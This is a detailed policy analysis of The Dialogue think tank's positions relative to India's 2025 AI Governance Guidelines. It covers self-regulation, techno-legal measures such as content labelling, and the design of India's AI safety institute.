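# The Dialogue and India's AI Governance Guidelines

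## The think tank, the two government documents and the public record

The Dialogue is a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. Its staff write on the law of privacy, online platforms and artificial intelligence, and it hosts an AI policy coalition of companies, universities and research groups. In 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published two documents on how the country should govern AI. A subcommittee of experts wrote the first, the "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development" (the subcommittee report), which MeitY opened for public comment on 6 January. The second, the India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines), came out on 5 November. Under the Guidelines, existing regulators apply existing law to AI, companies adopt further safeguards voluntarily, and India passes no separate AI law for now.

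### The Dialogue

Kazim Rizvi is the think tank's Founding Director, according to *Kazim Rizvi*, a speaker profile from ITIF, a policy institute in Washington. He earlier worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi, according to People Matters' *Kazim Rizvi*. The legal publisher SCC Online carries a column by the think tank's staff. SCC Online's *The Dialogue* lists its subjects as privacy, the liability of online intermediaries, online safety, internet freedom, encryption, financial and health technology, e-commerce, online gaming and the future of work, "among other crucial issues", but does not mention AI by name. The University of Leeds, which employs the think tank's adviser Subhajit Basu, praises its "credible and constructive voice" in a notice titled *Professor Subhajit Basu appointed International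 Advisor of The Dialogue*.

None of these profiles gives a founding year or names a funder. This matters more than it would for a university centre, because The Dialogue also works closely with industry. In July 2024 it became the secretariat of the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), which had more than 30 members, including start-ups, companies, universities and research organisations, as Dixit reported in *CoRE-AI* (2024). Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Infosys, Ashoka University and the management school IIM Bangalore are members, according to BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI*. One of the coalition's stated purposes is to make sure that the government hears what industry, academics and start-ups think about regulation. It had more than 35 members by the end of September, when the software company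 SAS (2024) announced that it was joining.

A company's membership of the coalition is not evidence that it pays The Dialogue. CoRE-AI's positions belong to a much wider group, and readers should not take them for the think tank's own. The launch also gives some idea of the think tank's access to government. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, sent a video message welcoming the coalition's input, and sixteen months later he signed the foreword to the Guidelines. Such access is common among policy groups in Delhi and does not show who shaped which paragraph.

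Two staff members besides Rizvi matter to the record on AI. Jameela Sahiba, a lawyer, was Senior Programme Manager for the AI vertical (the organisation's word for a department) in October 2024. The CapTable's *Jameela Sahiba* adds that she ran its outreach to parliament and government, and was previously chief of staff to Amar Patnaik, a member of the upper house. Kamesh Shekar's position is less clear. USENIX's *Kamesh Shekar* describes him as leading privacy and data governance, while an undated biography from Berlin Science Week says he leads the AI vertical as well. He and Sahiba may have held the AI post at different times, or the titles may be loose; the biographies do not show who holds it now.

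### From the subcommittee to the Guidelines

The government's work on the two documents began in 2023 with an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief adviser on science. A subcommittee on AI governance followed, headed by Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the data science and AI department at the engineering institute IIT Madras. Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, a law-firm summary, says that MeitY established the subcommittee on 9 November 2023. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US–India business forum, gives the same date for the advisory group. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* gives only the year for the group and credits the group, rather than the ministry, with creating the subcommittee.

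MeitY first asked for comments on the subcommittee report by 27 January 2025 and then allowed another month. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. More than 2,500 submissions arrived from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee to review the comments and draft a final text. Ravindran chaired this one too, and two colleagues from the subcommittee joined him: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology group iSPIRT. Other members included the lawyer Rahul Matthan, the policy researcher Amlan Mohanty and several officials. Nobody from The Dialogue sat on the committee. Some members had already argued in print for ideas that the final text adopted. The text cites Mohanty's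 paper on making AI self-regulation work and a set of questions and answers on techno-legal regulation from Sharma's iSPIRT. It also cites work from Carnegie India, the Aapti Institute and the Centre for Communication Governance, but nothing from The Dialogue. This is weak evidence about influence, because the references list published work and leave out the submissions.

The subcommittee had made six recommendations:

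1. An inter-ministerial body should coordinate AI governance across the government.
2. MeitY should set up a technical secretariat to advise that body.
3. The secretariat should run a database of AI incidents, so that policy rests on harms that have actually occurred.
4. The secretariat should persuade companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency.
5. It should also examine which technological measures could reduce AI risks.
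6. A sub-group should work with MeitY on provisions for a proposed Digital India Act, a planned overhaul of the country's internet law.

Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* points out that these proposals drew heavily on the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The Guidelines adapt for every sector the seven "sutras", or guiding principles, that a Reserve Bank of India committee proposed for AI in finance in August 2025. They are trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third has drawn the most notice, though its full wording is milder than its title. It reads "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", so a regulator who sees a serious risk can argue that other things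 are not equal.

The recommendations fall under six pillars. The first two, infrastructure and capacity building, cover computing power, data and training. The policy and regulation pillar deals with gaps in existing law, such as uncertainty over whether an AI system that generates text counts as an "intermediary" under an internet statute from 2000. The risk mitigation pillar proposes an India-specific risk framework and a national incident database. Under accountability, the committee wanted liability to depend on an actor's role and to rise with the level of risk and any failure of due diligence. The last pillar is institutions. An action plan sorts the tasks into short, medium and long term, without fixing calendar dates.

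The Guidelines are non-binding. They create no offence, licence or regulator with powers of its own, although the laws they discuss, on data protection, consumer protection and crime, still bind anyone who builds or uses AI. Some recommendations use stronger words, such as "mandate" for grievance procedures and "require" for human oversight in sensitive sectors, but these would have no force until somebody turned them into rules. The committee judged a separate AI law unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks", which left the question open, and it came up again in 2026.

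### What changed between January and November

Commentators disagreed about how far the second document departed from the first. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), described the Guidelines as building on the January report and putting its recommendations into practice. A news report carried by LexisNexis described a sharper break, in which the earlier framework's stress on minimising risk was scaled back in favour of innovation with guardrails. Both readings are partly right, because the principles and tone changed considerably while the institutional plan kept its outline and gained detail. Four ideas show this best, and The Dialogue's views are compared on the same four.

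**Techno-legal measures.** A techno-legal approach builds legal requirements into the design of technical systems, so that the technology helps enforce or check compliance. The January document left this approach for the secretariat to study. The November document defined it, gave a worked example and recommended that government and industry use it "where appropriate". The example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, an Indian system for sharing financial data in which a digital consent token records a person's permission and data moves under its terms. The drafters considered extending the design to the data that developers use to train AI models. They wrote that this would make the use of personal data easier to audit, but that privacy-protecting techniques can lower a model's performance and controls on training data do little about what the model does afterwards. They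 wanted such tools to support law and voluntary measures, and advised using them where the regulatory aim is clear and many people stand to benefit. The government's later publicity left out most of this caution. In a February 2026 summary, its press office, PIB, calls the whole framework "principle-based, techno-legal".

Under self-regulation, companies voluntarily adopt principles, standards or codes that the law does not enforce. *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025) notes that the January draft already paired regulation with self-regulation by industry. The draft's specific request was for commitments on transparency. The Guidelines are much broader, covering technical standards, audits, self-certification and published test results. They also add incentives for firms that behave responsibly: access to regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings in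 which firms can test products with some legal protection), government certification, technical help and venture capital. MeitY expects that regulators may turn some voluntary measures into binding minimum requirements as the industry matures.

**Whole-of-government coordination.** Both documents take this approach, in which ministries and sector regulators coordinate their AI policy in place of a single AI regulator. The central bank would supervise AI in banking, for instance, and a central group would keep policies consistent. The Guidelines call this the AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The group was meant to be "small", but the illustrative list of members names fourteen institutions and ends with "etc." The bodies the government set up in 2026 only partly followed this plan.

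An AI safety institute is a public technical body that tests AI systems, researches their risks and helps to set standards, usually without regulatory powers. Between the two government documents, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), dated 31 January, announced one for India. It follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body sets the agenda and partner institutions do much of the work. The January recommendations had assigned the technical work to the secretariat inside MeitY. The November guidelines divided it between an expert committee, which would give strategic advice, and the institute, which would test systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Sector regulators would keep the power to enforce.

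### What The Dialogue has said, and in what form

Searches by title and by the names of Rizvi, Sahiba and Shekar found no submission by The Dialogue to the 2025 consultation. Those searches were not exhaustive, and the Guidelines give the number of submissions without naming the organisations behind them, so The Dialogue may well have sent one. Other groups' submissions are easy to find. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, published its comments on the subcommittee report and called the consultation "a welcome step". Without a similar text from The Dialogue, its general outlook is not enough to establish which of the six recommendations it supported or what it wanted changed.

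The few remaining items vary in weight. The most useful is an article, Sahiba (2024), *India's AI Safety Institute*, which backed a hub-and-spoke structure for such an institute three months before the government announced one. It carries her name and job title, so it is good evidence of what a senior member of staff thought but weaker evidence of an agreed institutional position. The research report "Towards Trustworthy AI: Sectoral Guidelines for Responsible Adoption" is better evidence of the institution's position than of any one person's views, because The Dialogue issued it as an organisation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Navigating the AI Horizon*, the report starts from the premise that trust in AI depends on ethical principles, legal compliance and systems that work reliably.

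Rizvi's public appearances are less informative. According to a reporter's paraphrase, he stressed the need for diverse perspectives in AI governance at the CoRE-AI launch, a view few people in the field would dispute. A September 2025 discussion at ITIF, the Washington institute, was about how the United States might bring developing countries into an AI alliance, a foreign policy question not closely related to the two Indian documents.

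| Date | Item | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | "Towards Trustworthy AI", which Tech Policy Press describes | Research report by the organisation |
| July 2024 | Rizvi's remarks at the CoRE-AI launch, from Dixit | Press paraphrase |
| 22 October 2024 | Article on India's AI safety institute by Sahiba | Signed article by a staff member |
| 16 September 2025 | Discussion of the Global South and a US AI alliance, on the ITIF profile of Rizvi | Public event |

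Nothing in the table comments directly on the subcommittee report or the Guidelines. The October 2024 article comes closest, because it discusses an institution that was later placed near the centre of the Guidelines' plan. But it argues about what India should build, and it appeared before the government had published either document. Agreement between the article and the Guidelines would not by itself show that one led to the other.

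## Techno-legal measures and self-regulation

The Dialogue set out its view of AI regulation before either government document existed, mostly in a 2023 conference paper by four of its staff and in the report "Towards Trustworthy AI", which Jameela Sahiba introduced in a Tech Policy Press article on 8 March 2024. The Dialogue argued that companies should follow common principles, sector regulators should adapt those principles to their own fields, and outsiders should audit the results.

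### The Dialogue's sectoral approach

Sahiba wrote the report with Rama Veda Shree, Bhoomika Agarwal and Kamesh Shekar. They surveyed existing AI regulations and drew nine principles from them: transparency and explainability, accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, reliability and safety, human autonomy, privacy and data protection, social and environmental sustainability, governance and oversight, and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). They then worked out what the principles would require in finance and healthcare, which they chose because financial transactions are sensitive and AI can affect decisions about a patient's care.

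The transparency recommendations suggest why the advice is organised by sector. A financial firm's technical measures are documentation, audits and careful model choice, and it should also set up an ethics committee and educate its customers. A hospital needs interpretable systems and third-party audits, as well as patients' informed consent and staff training. The advice also differs for developers, deployers (organisations that use AI in their own work) and end users. Sahiba's article does not say what should happen to a company that ignores this advice.

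The conference paper *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues, 2023) goes further into law and enforcement. It compares AI to a cylinder of cooking gas, because a household can cause an accident by mishandling it even if the manufacturer takes every precaution. The paper therefore gives deployers a long list of duties, which include measuring a system's effects, auditing it periodically, checking its vendor's security and letting staff override it. If the system causes harm, deployers should put things right, which may include paying compensation. The people affected also have duties, such as learning how AI works and taking care with their own data. That is a lot to expect of those who know least about a system, although the paper says they would need help from companies and government.

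Shekar and colleagues thought India should eventually adopt one consistent regulation for AI. Until then, they wanted regulators to coordinate closely, with each adapting the principles to its own sector. They expected uniform rules to produce compliance, at a cost, but not cooperation, so they proposed a market mechanism. An independent agency would audit a company, and the government or an authorised body would then accredit it for a nominal fee, giving it an advantage over its competitors.

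The paper reflects the views of four staff members in 2023, not necessarily the institution's agreed position. It was a submission to GigaNet, an academic network on internet governance, and is marked "Not for Circulation". Its expert reviewers included a retired civil servant, a former researcher at Italy's data protection authority, and a vice president of SAS, the software company that joined The Dialogue's CoRE-AI coalition a year later.

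Two later sources lean towards voluntary action but don't settle how far it should go. In *The complexity and impact of AI*, a Storyboard18 article whose views he describes as personal, Kazim Rizvi argued that companies, officials and civil society produce inconsistent standards when they work separately. CoRE-AI aims to build public trust through voluntary industry guidelines and standards, according to CDO Magazine (2024), though that is the aim of a coalition with many members, not of The Dialogue alone. Neither source discusses the two government documents. Most of the technical tools that The Dialogue's staff recommended are ones a company would run on itself, whereas a techno-legal measure goes further by helping someone else enforce a rule.

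### How a techno-legal measure works

The government describes its approach as combining legal safeguards with technology rather than relying on regulation or the market alone. It funds research on deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity at the Indian Institutes of Technology and similar bodies, according to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*. After the Guidelines, the Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper on the techno-legal approach, which The Federal's *Indias AI governance guidelines* dates to 23 January 2026. On this account, the state writes the rules and pays for some of the tools, rather than only asking companies to build compliance into their products.

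Labels on synthetic media are the easiest example to follow. Suppose someone uses a commercial AI tool to make a video in which a minister appears to announce that a bank has failed.

1. The company that runs the tool adds a visible label and hides a watermark in the images. It also attaches a provenance record, which states what made the file and when. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file, and the company signs the fingerprint with a secret digital key.
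2. The user uploads the video to a social media platform and declares whether AI made it.
3. The platform does not have to trust the user. It computes the fingerprint again, checks the signature against the company's public key and scans for the watermark.
4. If the record or the watermark checks out, the platform shows viewers a label. The law can make each step a duty and penalise a company that skips it.

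A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove who typed the prompt, and a valid camera record does not rule out a staged scene. A missing record proves nothing, since most genuine videos also lack one.

The measure fails most easily between the first and second steps, before the file reaches the platform. If the user plays the video and records the screen, the new file has no provenance record. The hidden watermark may survive, but Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in technical tests that basic edits can often remove watermarks. A forger can also run a freely available model at home and leave the marks out. A platform may be unable to read another company's watermark, which is why Ofcom favours greater standardisation. In Storyboard18's *MeitY’s draft rules promise safer digital space for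 brands*, Divye Agarwal, co-founder of the media company Bingelabs, said he wanted India to build shared infrastructure for watermarks and verification. Even with such infrastructure, labels would mostly catch material from people who are not trying hard to hide its origin. Ofcom recommends using labels alongside AI classifiers and systems for reporting deepfakes.

India has made labelling AI-generated content a legal duty. MeitY's draft of 22 October 2025 would have required AI and social media platforms to label all such content, with a label covering 10% of the content area, according to afaqs!'s *In 2026, call it what it is*. Critics thought so large a label would spoil artistic work. The lawyer Arun Prabhu, quoted in NLIU's *India's Deepfake Dilemma* (2026), objected that the draft ignored whether anyone intended to deceive, so it could discourage people from posting genuine material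 they had merely cleaned up. The final rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, dropped the 10% minimum and exempted routine editing in good faith, but kept the duty to label.

### The case for self-regulation

IIT Madras' *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India* (2025) is the most developed Indian argument for voluntary rules, and its author, Amlan Mohanty, joined the committee that drafted the Guidelines a few months later. Mohanty sets five conditions for calling a scheme self-regulation:

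- Companies opt in freely.
- No court can enforce the scheme.
- A company that breaks its word may face expulsion from an industry body or damage to its reputation, but no civil or criminal penalty.
- The measures are flexible enough to suit different companies and to change with the technology.
- Government and civil society take part alongside industry.

Mohanty argues that companies know their own systems better than officials do and can revise a code faster than a legislature can amend a statute. If they handle routine risks themselves, regulators can concentrate on the serious ones. Policymakers can also learn from companies' transparency reports how the market behaves and where the law has gaps, and so base later rules on evidence. Common practices would also help Indian companies sell abroad. He calls voluntary rules a comprehensive approach to reducing risk in their own right, not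 just a step towards legislation.

However, he does not expect goodwill to be enough. He recommends classifying uses of AI by risk, based on evidence of harm in India, and applying self-regulation only where it fits. He says the government should endorse the voluntary codes and reward companies that adopt them, for instance by making adoption a condition of public contracts or IndiaAI mission funding. He also wants companies to publish transparency reports, certify themselves against standards and, where feasible, commission audits. In the long term, he suggests, industry bodies could supervise their members in some high-risk sectors.

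These incentives are in some tension with his first condition. A start-up that sells mainly to the government can hardly opt out of a code that determines who may bid for contracts. This may be a strength in practice, since it gives the code some force without a new law, but it makes the scheme closer to regulation through government purchasing than to free choice. Mohanty's evidence is also limited. He surveyed the literature and interviewed more than a dozen anonymous experts, who generally agreed that India needed self-regulation but disagreed about whether it should extend to high-risk uses. The interviews show what informed people expect companies to do, but he did not measure what companies had done.

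### Objections and replies

Critics of the Guidelines object most often to the lack of enforcement. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* that principles such as fairness remain aspirations without a statute, enforcement powers and independent oversight. Supporters can answer that existing law already punishes fraud and protects consumers, and that voluntary reporting would show which new duties are worth imposing. The Dialogue's 2023 paper predates these objections but addresses the same problem by proposing independent audit and accreditation. Accreditation would help customers recognise careful companies, but it would do much less about careless ones because they need not apply.

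In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (2025), Shefali Malhotra, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, cites corruption at the former Medical Council of India and the Satyam and Nirav Modi scandals as failures of industry-led oversight. The comparisons are awkward because the Medical Council was a statutory body and the two scandals were frauds that broke existing law. A supporter of voluntary rules could reply that binding rules failed in these cases too, though The Dialogue has not done so.

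Her argument about competition is harder to answer. She says voluntary commitments work better when customers can leave a company that behaves badly, but a market study by India's competition authority found that a few large firms dominate several levels of the AI industry. Mohanty's incentives partly address this, since a government that buys a lot of AI can exert some of the pressure that customers cannot. The same objection applies to The Dialogue's accreditation scheme, because an advantage over competitors matters little to a company that has few of them.

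The research and advocacy group IT for Change asked MeitY for mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents, baseline commitments for all AI systems and a public repository of algorithms. Mandatory reporting could include confidentiality and simple forms to address the possible objections that companies report more candidly when a report cannot be used against them and that small firms would struggle with the paperwork. The Dialogue has no recorded position on compulsory reporting. It agrees with IT for Change on sector-specific guidance, which IT for Change called vital in health and other sensitive fields.

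Another objection is that self-regulation by companies leaves out the state. The Internet Freedom Foundation wanted stricter duties for AI in welfare and policing, including public registers of algorithms and a right to a human alternative for essential services. The constitution already binds the government, but a person who does not know that an algorithm stopped their rations will have trouble bringing a constitutional case. The Dialogue's framework is broader than a code for private companies, because Shekar and colleagues counted law enforcement among the deployers who should audit their systems and allow human override. They also suggested a registry of AI systems to help auditors, but did not say it should be public.

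Critics raise separate concerns about techno-legal tools. In its comments on the subcommittee report, the Centre for Internet & Society asked whether central and state governments had the capacity to run them, and what would happen to people without internet access. It cited Bhumi, a programme that put land records on a blockchain, which had some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. It wanted the government to map existing laws and strengthen existing regulators first. The Internet Freedom Foundation worries more about surveillance, because digital consent records could give everyone in the AI supply chain a permanent, traceable identity. It sees more danger when these records are linked to Aadhaar, the national digital identity system.

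The reply to both groups is that techno-legal measures vary widely. A watermark can identify the tool that made an image without identifying the person who used it, and it does not make anyone's access to land or food depend on a database. The foundation credits the Guidelines with improving on the January draft, which in its view had called for identity markers on AI-generated content. The Dialogue has not answered the surveillance objection. Its staff had taken much the same view as the Centre for Internet & Society on mapping the law first, asking the government to agree on a definition of AI and then remove overlaps and conflicts between existing laws.

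Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, thought the Guidelines offered little on liability. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) noted that the government had singled out only deepfakes, a politically sensitive issue, for regulation and had left facial recognition in public services alone. A defender might say that liability rules written before the courts have seen many cases will fit badly. The Dialogue replies that responsibility should follow the harm each party could cause, with deployers compensating those they injure. This division is reasonable, but without a rule that a court can apply, the injured person still depends on general law or the company's goodwill.

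### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

Much of this disagreement depends on whether companies carry out voluntary commitments without any legal threat. Mohanty's approach saves time and public money if they mostly do, but if they do so only when it suits them, the critics are right that the people most at risk will get the least protection.

The best evidence in this debate is a 2024 MIT Technology Review assessment, cited by Malhotra, of the pledges that AI companies had made to the White House. The companies had made technical progress, with more watermarking and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They did badly on consumer protection, the use of personal data without consent and environmental damage. They seem to have kept the promises that also improved their products and neglected those that would have required some sacrifice. One assessment of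 one set of pledges cannot establish a general rule, but it fits the critics' account better than Mohanty's.

Evidence from India is more limited. In an early 2024 survey by the Centre for Internet & Society, 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies reported auditing or evaluating their data privacy and security measures. Many organisations therefore check themselves even without an AI law. But the figures are self-reported, contracts or other laws may have prompted the privacy audits, and about a third of the technology companies did not report any such checks.

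Mint's editorial *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) treated the Guidelines as a test of corporate compliance that would show whether India needed a dedicated law. The Guidelines could have produced better evidence on that question. A real test would need a list of commitments, a date for checking them and an outsider to do the checking. The Guidelines' action plan has no calendar dates, though the Internet Freedom Foundation understood MeitY to be allowing 9–12 months, ending between August and November 2026, before considering whether to make some measures mandatory. MeitY had also said from the start that voluntary measures might become binding, so a company's good behaviour during this period is not evidence of what it would do without the threat of a law.

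Meanwhile, the authorities stopped relying on voluntary action in some areas, such as synthetic media, where the labelling rules applied. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that in June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI, and then published draft guidance on managing model risks. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that the telecom regulator issued draft guidelines for the sector on 30 October. Sector regulators were thus adapting general principles to their fields, as The Dialogue's staff had wanted in 2023, but the central bank set deadlines rather than using accreditation, which the staff had proposed.

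The national government also moved towards legislation. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law," he said, according to Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, and again called for a techno-legal approach. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he put safety first and expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with deepfakes and cyberattacks. Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Only months earlier, the government had said that a law covering all sectors was not yet necessary.

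None of this means the government had tested self-regulation and found it had failed. Vaishnaw spoke about the dangers of the technology and did not accuse companies of breaking particular promises. A law could leave much of the present approach in place by setting a few duties and letting industry codes fill in the details. Critics want more than that, and Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026) argues for a statute that is based on levels of risk, as in the European Union, and holds the state to the same standard as business.

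The consultation paper was due by early November. On 6 December it was still unpublished, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Brief searches found no comment by The Dialogue on the minister's announcements or the delay. In 2023, its staff preferred a single AI regulation in the long term, which suggests that The Dialogue would not oppose a law on principle. But they wrote this three years earlier, and did not say when the regulation should be introduced or which duties it should contain.

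## Government coordination and the AI safety institute

In 2023 The Dialogue's staff asked regulators to coordinate more closely. Jameela Sahiba, one of those staff members, discussed the AI safety institute that India was preparing to create in an article of 22 October 2024. She expected the institute to form part of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar of the IndiaAI Mission.

### Sahiba's design

Sahiba took a different lesson from each of three foreign institutes. Britain had built its AI Safety Institute like a start-up inside government, and she thought India would need the same agility because the field was moving so fast. The United States had placed its institute in NIST, the national standards body, which brought more than 280 organisations into a consortium to develop guidelines and standards. Singapore had given the job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, and she valued its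 emphasis on transparency about AI-generated content.

These lessons are mostly about organisation. Sahiba notes that the British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, but does not say what it was for. Its purpose was to test "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, as *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, had explained that June.

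Her proposals for India are close to the tasks that MeitY set out for the institute in the Guidelines a year later.

| Sahiba, October 2024 | The Guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| A hub sets the agenda. Start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies are the spokes. | The institute "can operate on a hub-and-spoke model" with its own secretariat. The glossary mentions universities, industry, start-ups and government as collaborators, but not civil society. |
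| A safety framework for applications, adapted to sectors such as healthcare, finance and logistics | Draft standards and testing methods, prepared with sector regulators |
| Advice to policymakers and companies, in addition to testing and standards | Advice to both, guidance notes on how existing law applies to AI, and forecasts of its effects on jobs, privacy and competition |
| Work on harms particular to India's languages, cultures and society | Tools to reduce bias and test fairness. A separate recommendation asks for an Indian risk framework that covers vulnerable groups. |
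| A bridge between developed and developing countries on safety norms | Representing India in the international network of AI safety institutes |
| Generous funding and leading researchers | "Adequate resources", with no figure |

The two differ most on civil society. Sahiba calls AI safety a socio-technical problem, meaning culture and economic circumstances affect it as much as engineering does, and she wants technical experts to work with "social partners". For instance, a medical chatbot might pass every safety test in English and still mislead a patient who describes her symptoms in Bhojpuri. A local health charity could well notice this before a laboratory did. However, Sahiba does not say who would run the hub, or what would stop large companies, as spokes, from shaping the standards the institute applies to their products.

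### What India has built

The government was slow to say what kind of body it wanted the AI safety institute to be. In December 2024 the opposition politician Derek O'Brien asked in parliament whether the institute would advise rather than regulate. The written reply from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes the IndiaAI Mission over several pages but does not answer the question.

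It does list eight research projects, which the mission had chosen before the institute existed. IndiaAI announced the institute the following month and presented the projects as work under the same pillar. Universities and technical institutes take part in seven of them. IIT Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems. For the eighth project, Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms. Only the Raipur project's title mentions one of Sahiba's three sectors, and no title mentions Indian languages, although the researchers may still be working on them. A second call for proposals covered watermarking, deepfake detection, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and stress testing.

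In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become the institute's partners. Each partner would set up a "cell", which would serve as a spoke and carry out technical work assigned by the institute. Universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had technical expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. A civil society group registered as a trust could therefore apply, but one that documents harm to welfare claimants and employs no engineers would have struggled to qualify. Sahiba had a broader membership in mind. IndiaAI extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July 2025. Its announcements do not name the partners it selected or give the number of people working for the institute.

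India's AI safety budget is small, and far from what Sahiba recommended. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, cites MeitY figures that give the Safe and Trusted AI pillar 20.46 crore rupees (204.6 million) over five years. That is about 0.2% of the whole mission's 10,371.92 crore, and a fifth of what overheads and contingencies receive. The pillar also has to pay for research projects, which leaves even less for the institute itself unless it gets money from elsewhere.

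It is unclear whether the institute fully exists. IndiaAI wrote in May 2025 that it "has been established", and the Guidelines used similar words. But on 7 October 2026, twenty months after the launch, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still described its "formal constitution" as a future event, as reported in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). He said the pillar had 13 projects and would add more once that happened. A week earlier, an opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), had argued as if India had none. Most likely, the institute has so far been a programme of grants and partnerships, without the legal form or permanent staff of a separate organisation.

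Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in the same Business Standard report that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing systems, and developing Indian ones is part of the institute's mandate. Vatsa's claim may be too sweeping if he meant to include every academic dataset, but nobody in the report cited a benchmark from the institute.

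### Influence and rival designs

India adopted the structure that Sahiba recommended, but there is no evidence that her article was the reason. MeitY was already consulting on the institute when the article appeared. One response, the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), is dated 4 October. In September, Chaudhuri's *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024) had also proposed a physical centre connected to existing communities of innovators, which is similar to a hub with spokes. The government told parliament that industry, universities, civil society and international bodies had joined its consultation but did not name them, so The Dialogue could have taken part. Carnegie India's connection is easier to trace because Amlan Mohanty, one of the Guidelines' drafters, co-wrote its June essay.

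Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, proposed a more unusual institution than Sahiba did. It would be based in a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, and could have another name. Engineers from Kenya, Nauru, Germany and the United States would work there on farming, water and health, using cheap computing power and open-source models adapted to local data. Philanthropists could help fund it. It would have no role in regulation, which he would leave to ministries. He was partly responding to sceptics in industry and government, who had told him that the institute might become one more bureaucracy, or that India was considering it only because the West wanted it to.

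His plan would probably attract researchers who would avoid a government office. It is less convincing as a safety plan, because a laboratory that helps people build applications has little reason to look hard for their faults. Sahiba's version keeps the main focus on testing, standards and advice to government.

The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, wanted much more outside control. It asked for a body with central and state governments as invitees and at least 20% of its representation from civil society organisations that had raised AI safety issues. It also wanted every new AI product to have its own safety committee with one external member, drawn from a list that the institute would keep. Developers would not be able to deploy the product until the committee cleared it.

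This would protect the public in a way that Sahiba's plan does not, because her spokes can advise but cannot stop anything. It would also be close to a licensing system. Under the later Guidelines, regulators should avoid mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. There would not be enough qualified outsiders to give every chatbot and crop-disease app its own committee, and a committee with a single external member might not be very independent. The foundation's idea would be more practical if it covered only high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives welfare. Its 20% quota is easier to defend, since it would cost little and settle a question that Sahiba leaves open.

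### Applications and the most capable models

All three designs focus more on how people use AI in India than on the most powerful models, which foreign companies build. Government policy has the same emphasis. In September 2026, amid international calls to pause frontier development, IT ministry officials said India had no reason to slow down because its work was mostly on applications, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026).

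Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind the Guidelines, defended this order of priorities in the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He argued that poorer countries could use AI to improve basic healthcare, education and public services, so it would be wrong to begin the conversation with a tiny probability of human extinction. He also argued that safeguards should develop along with deployment. There is also a good practical case for these priorities, because most of the harm that an Indian regulator can prevent will occur in a particular hospital, bank or welfare office, and testing there can find faults that a general test of the model would miss.

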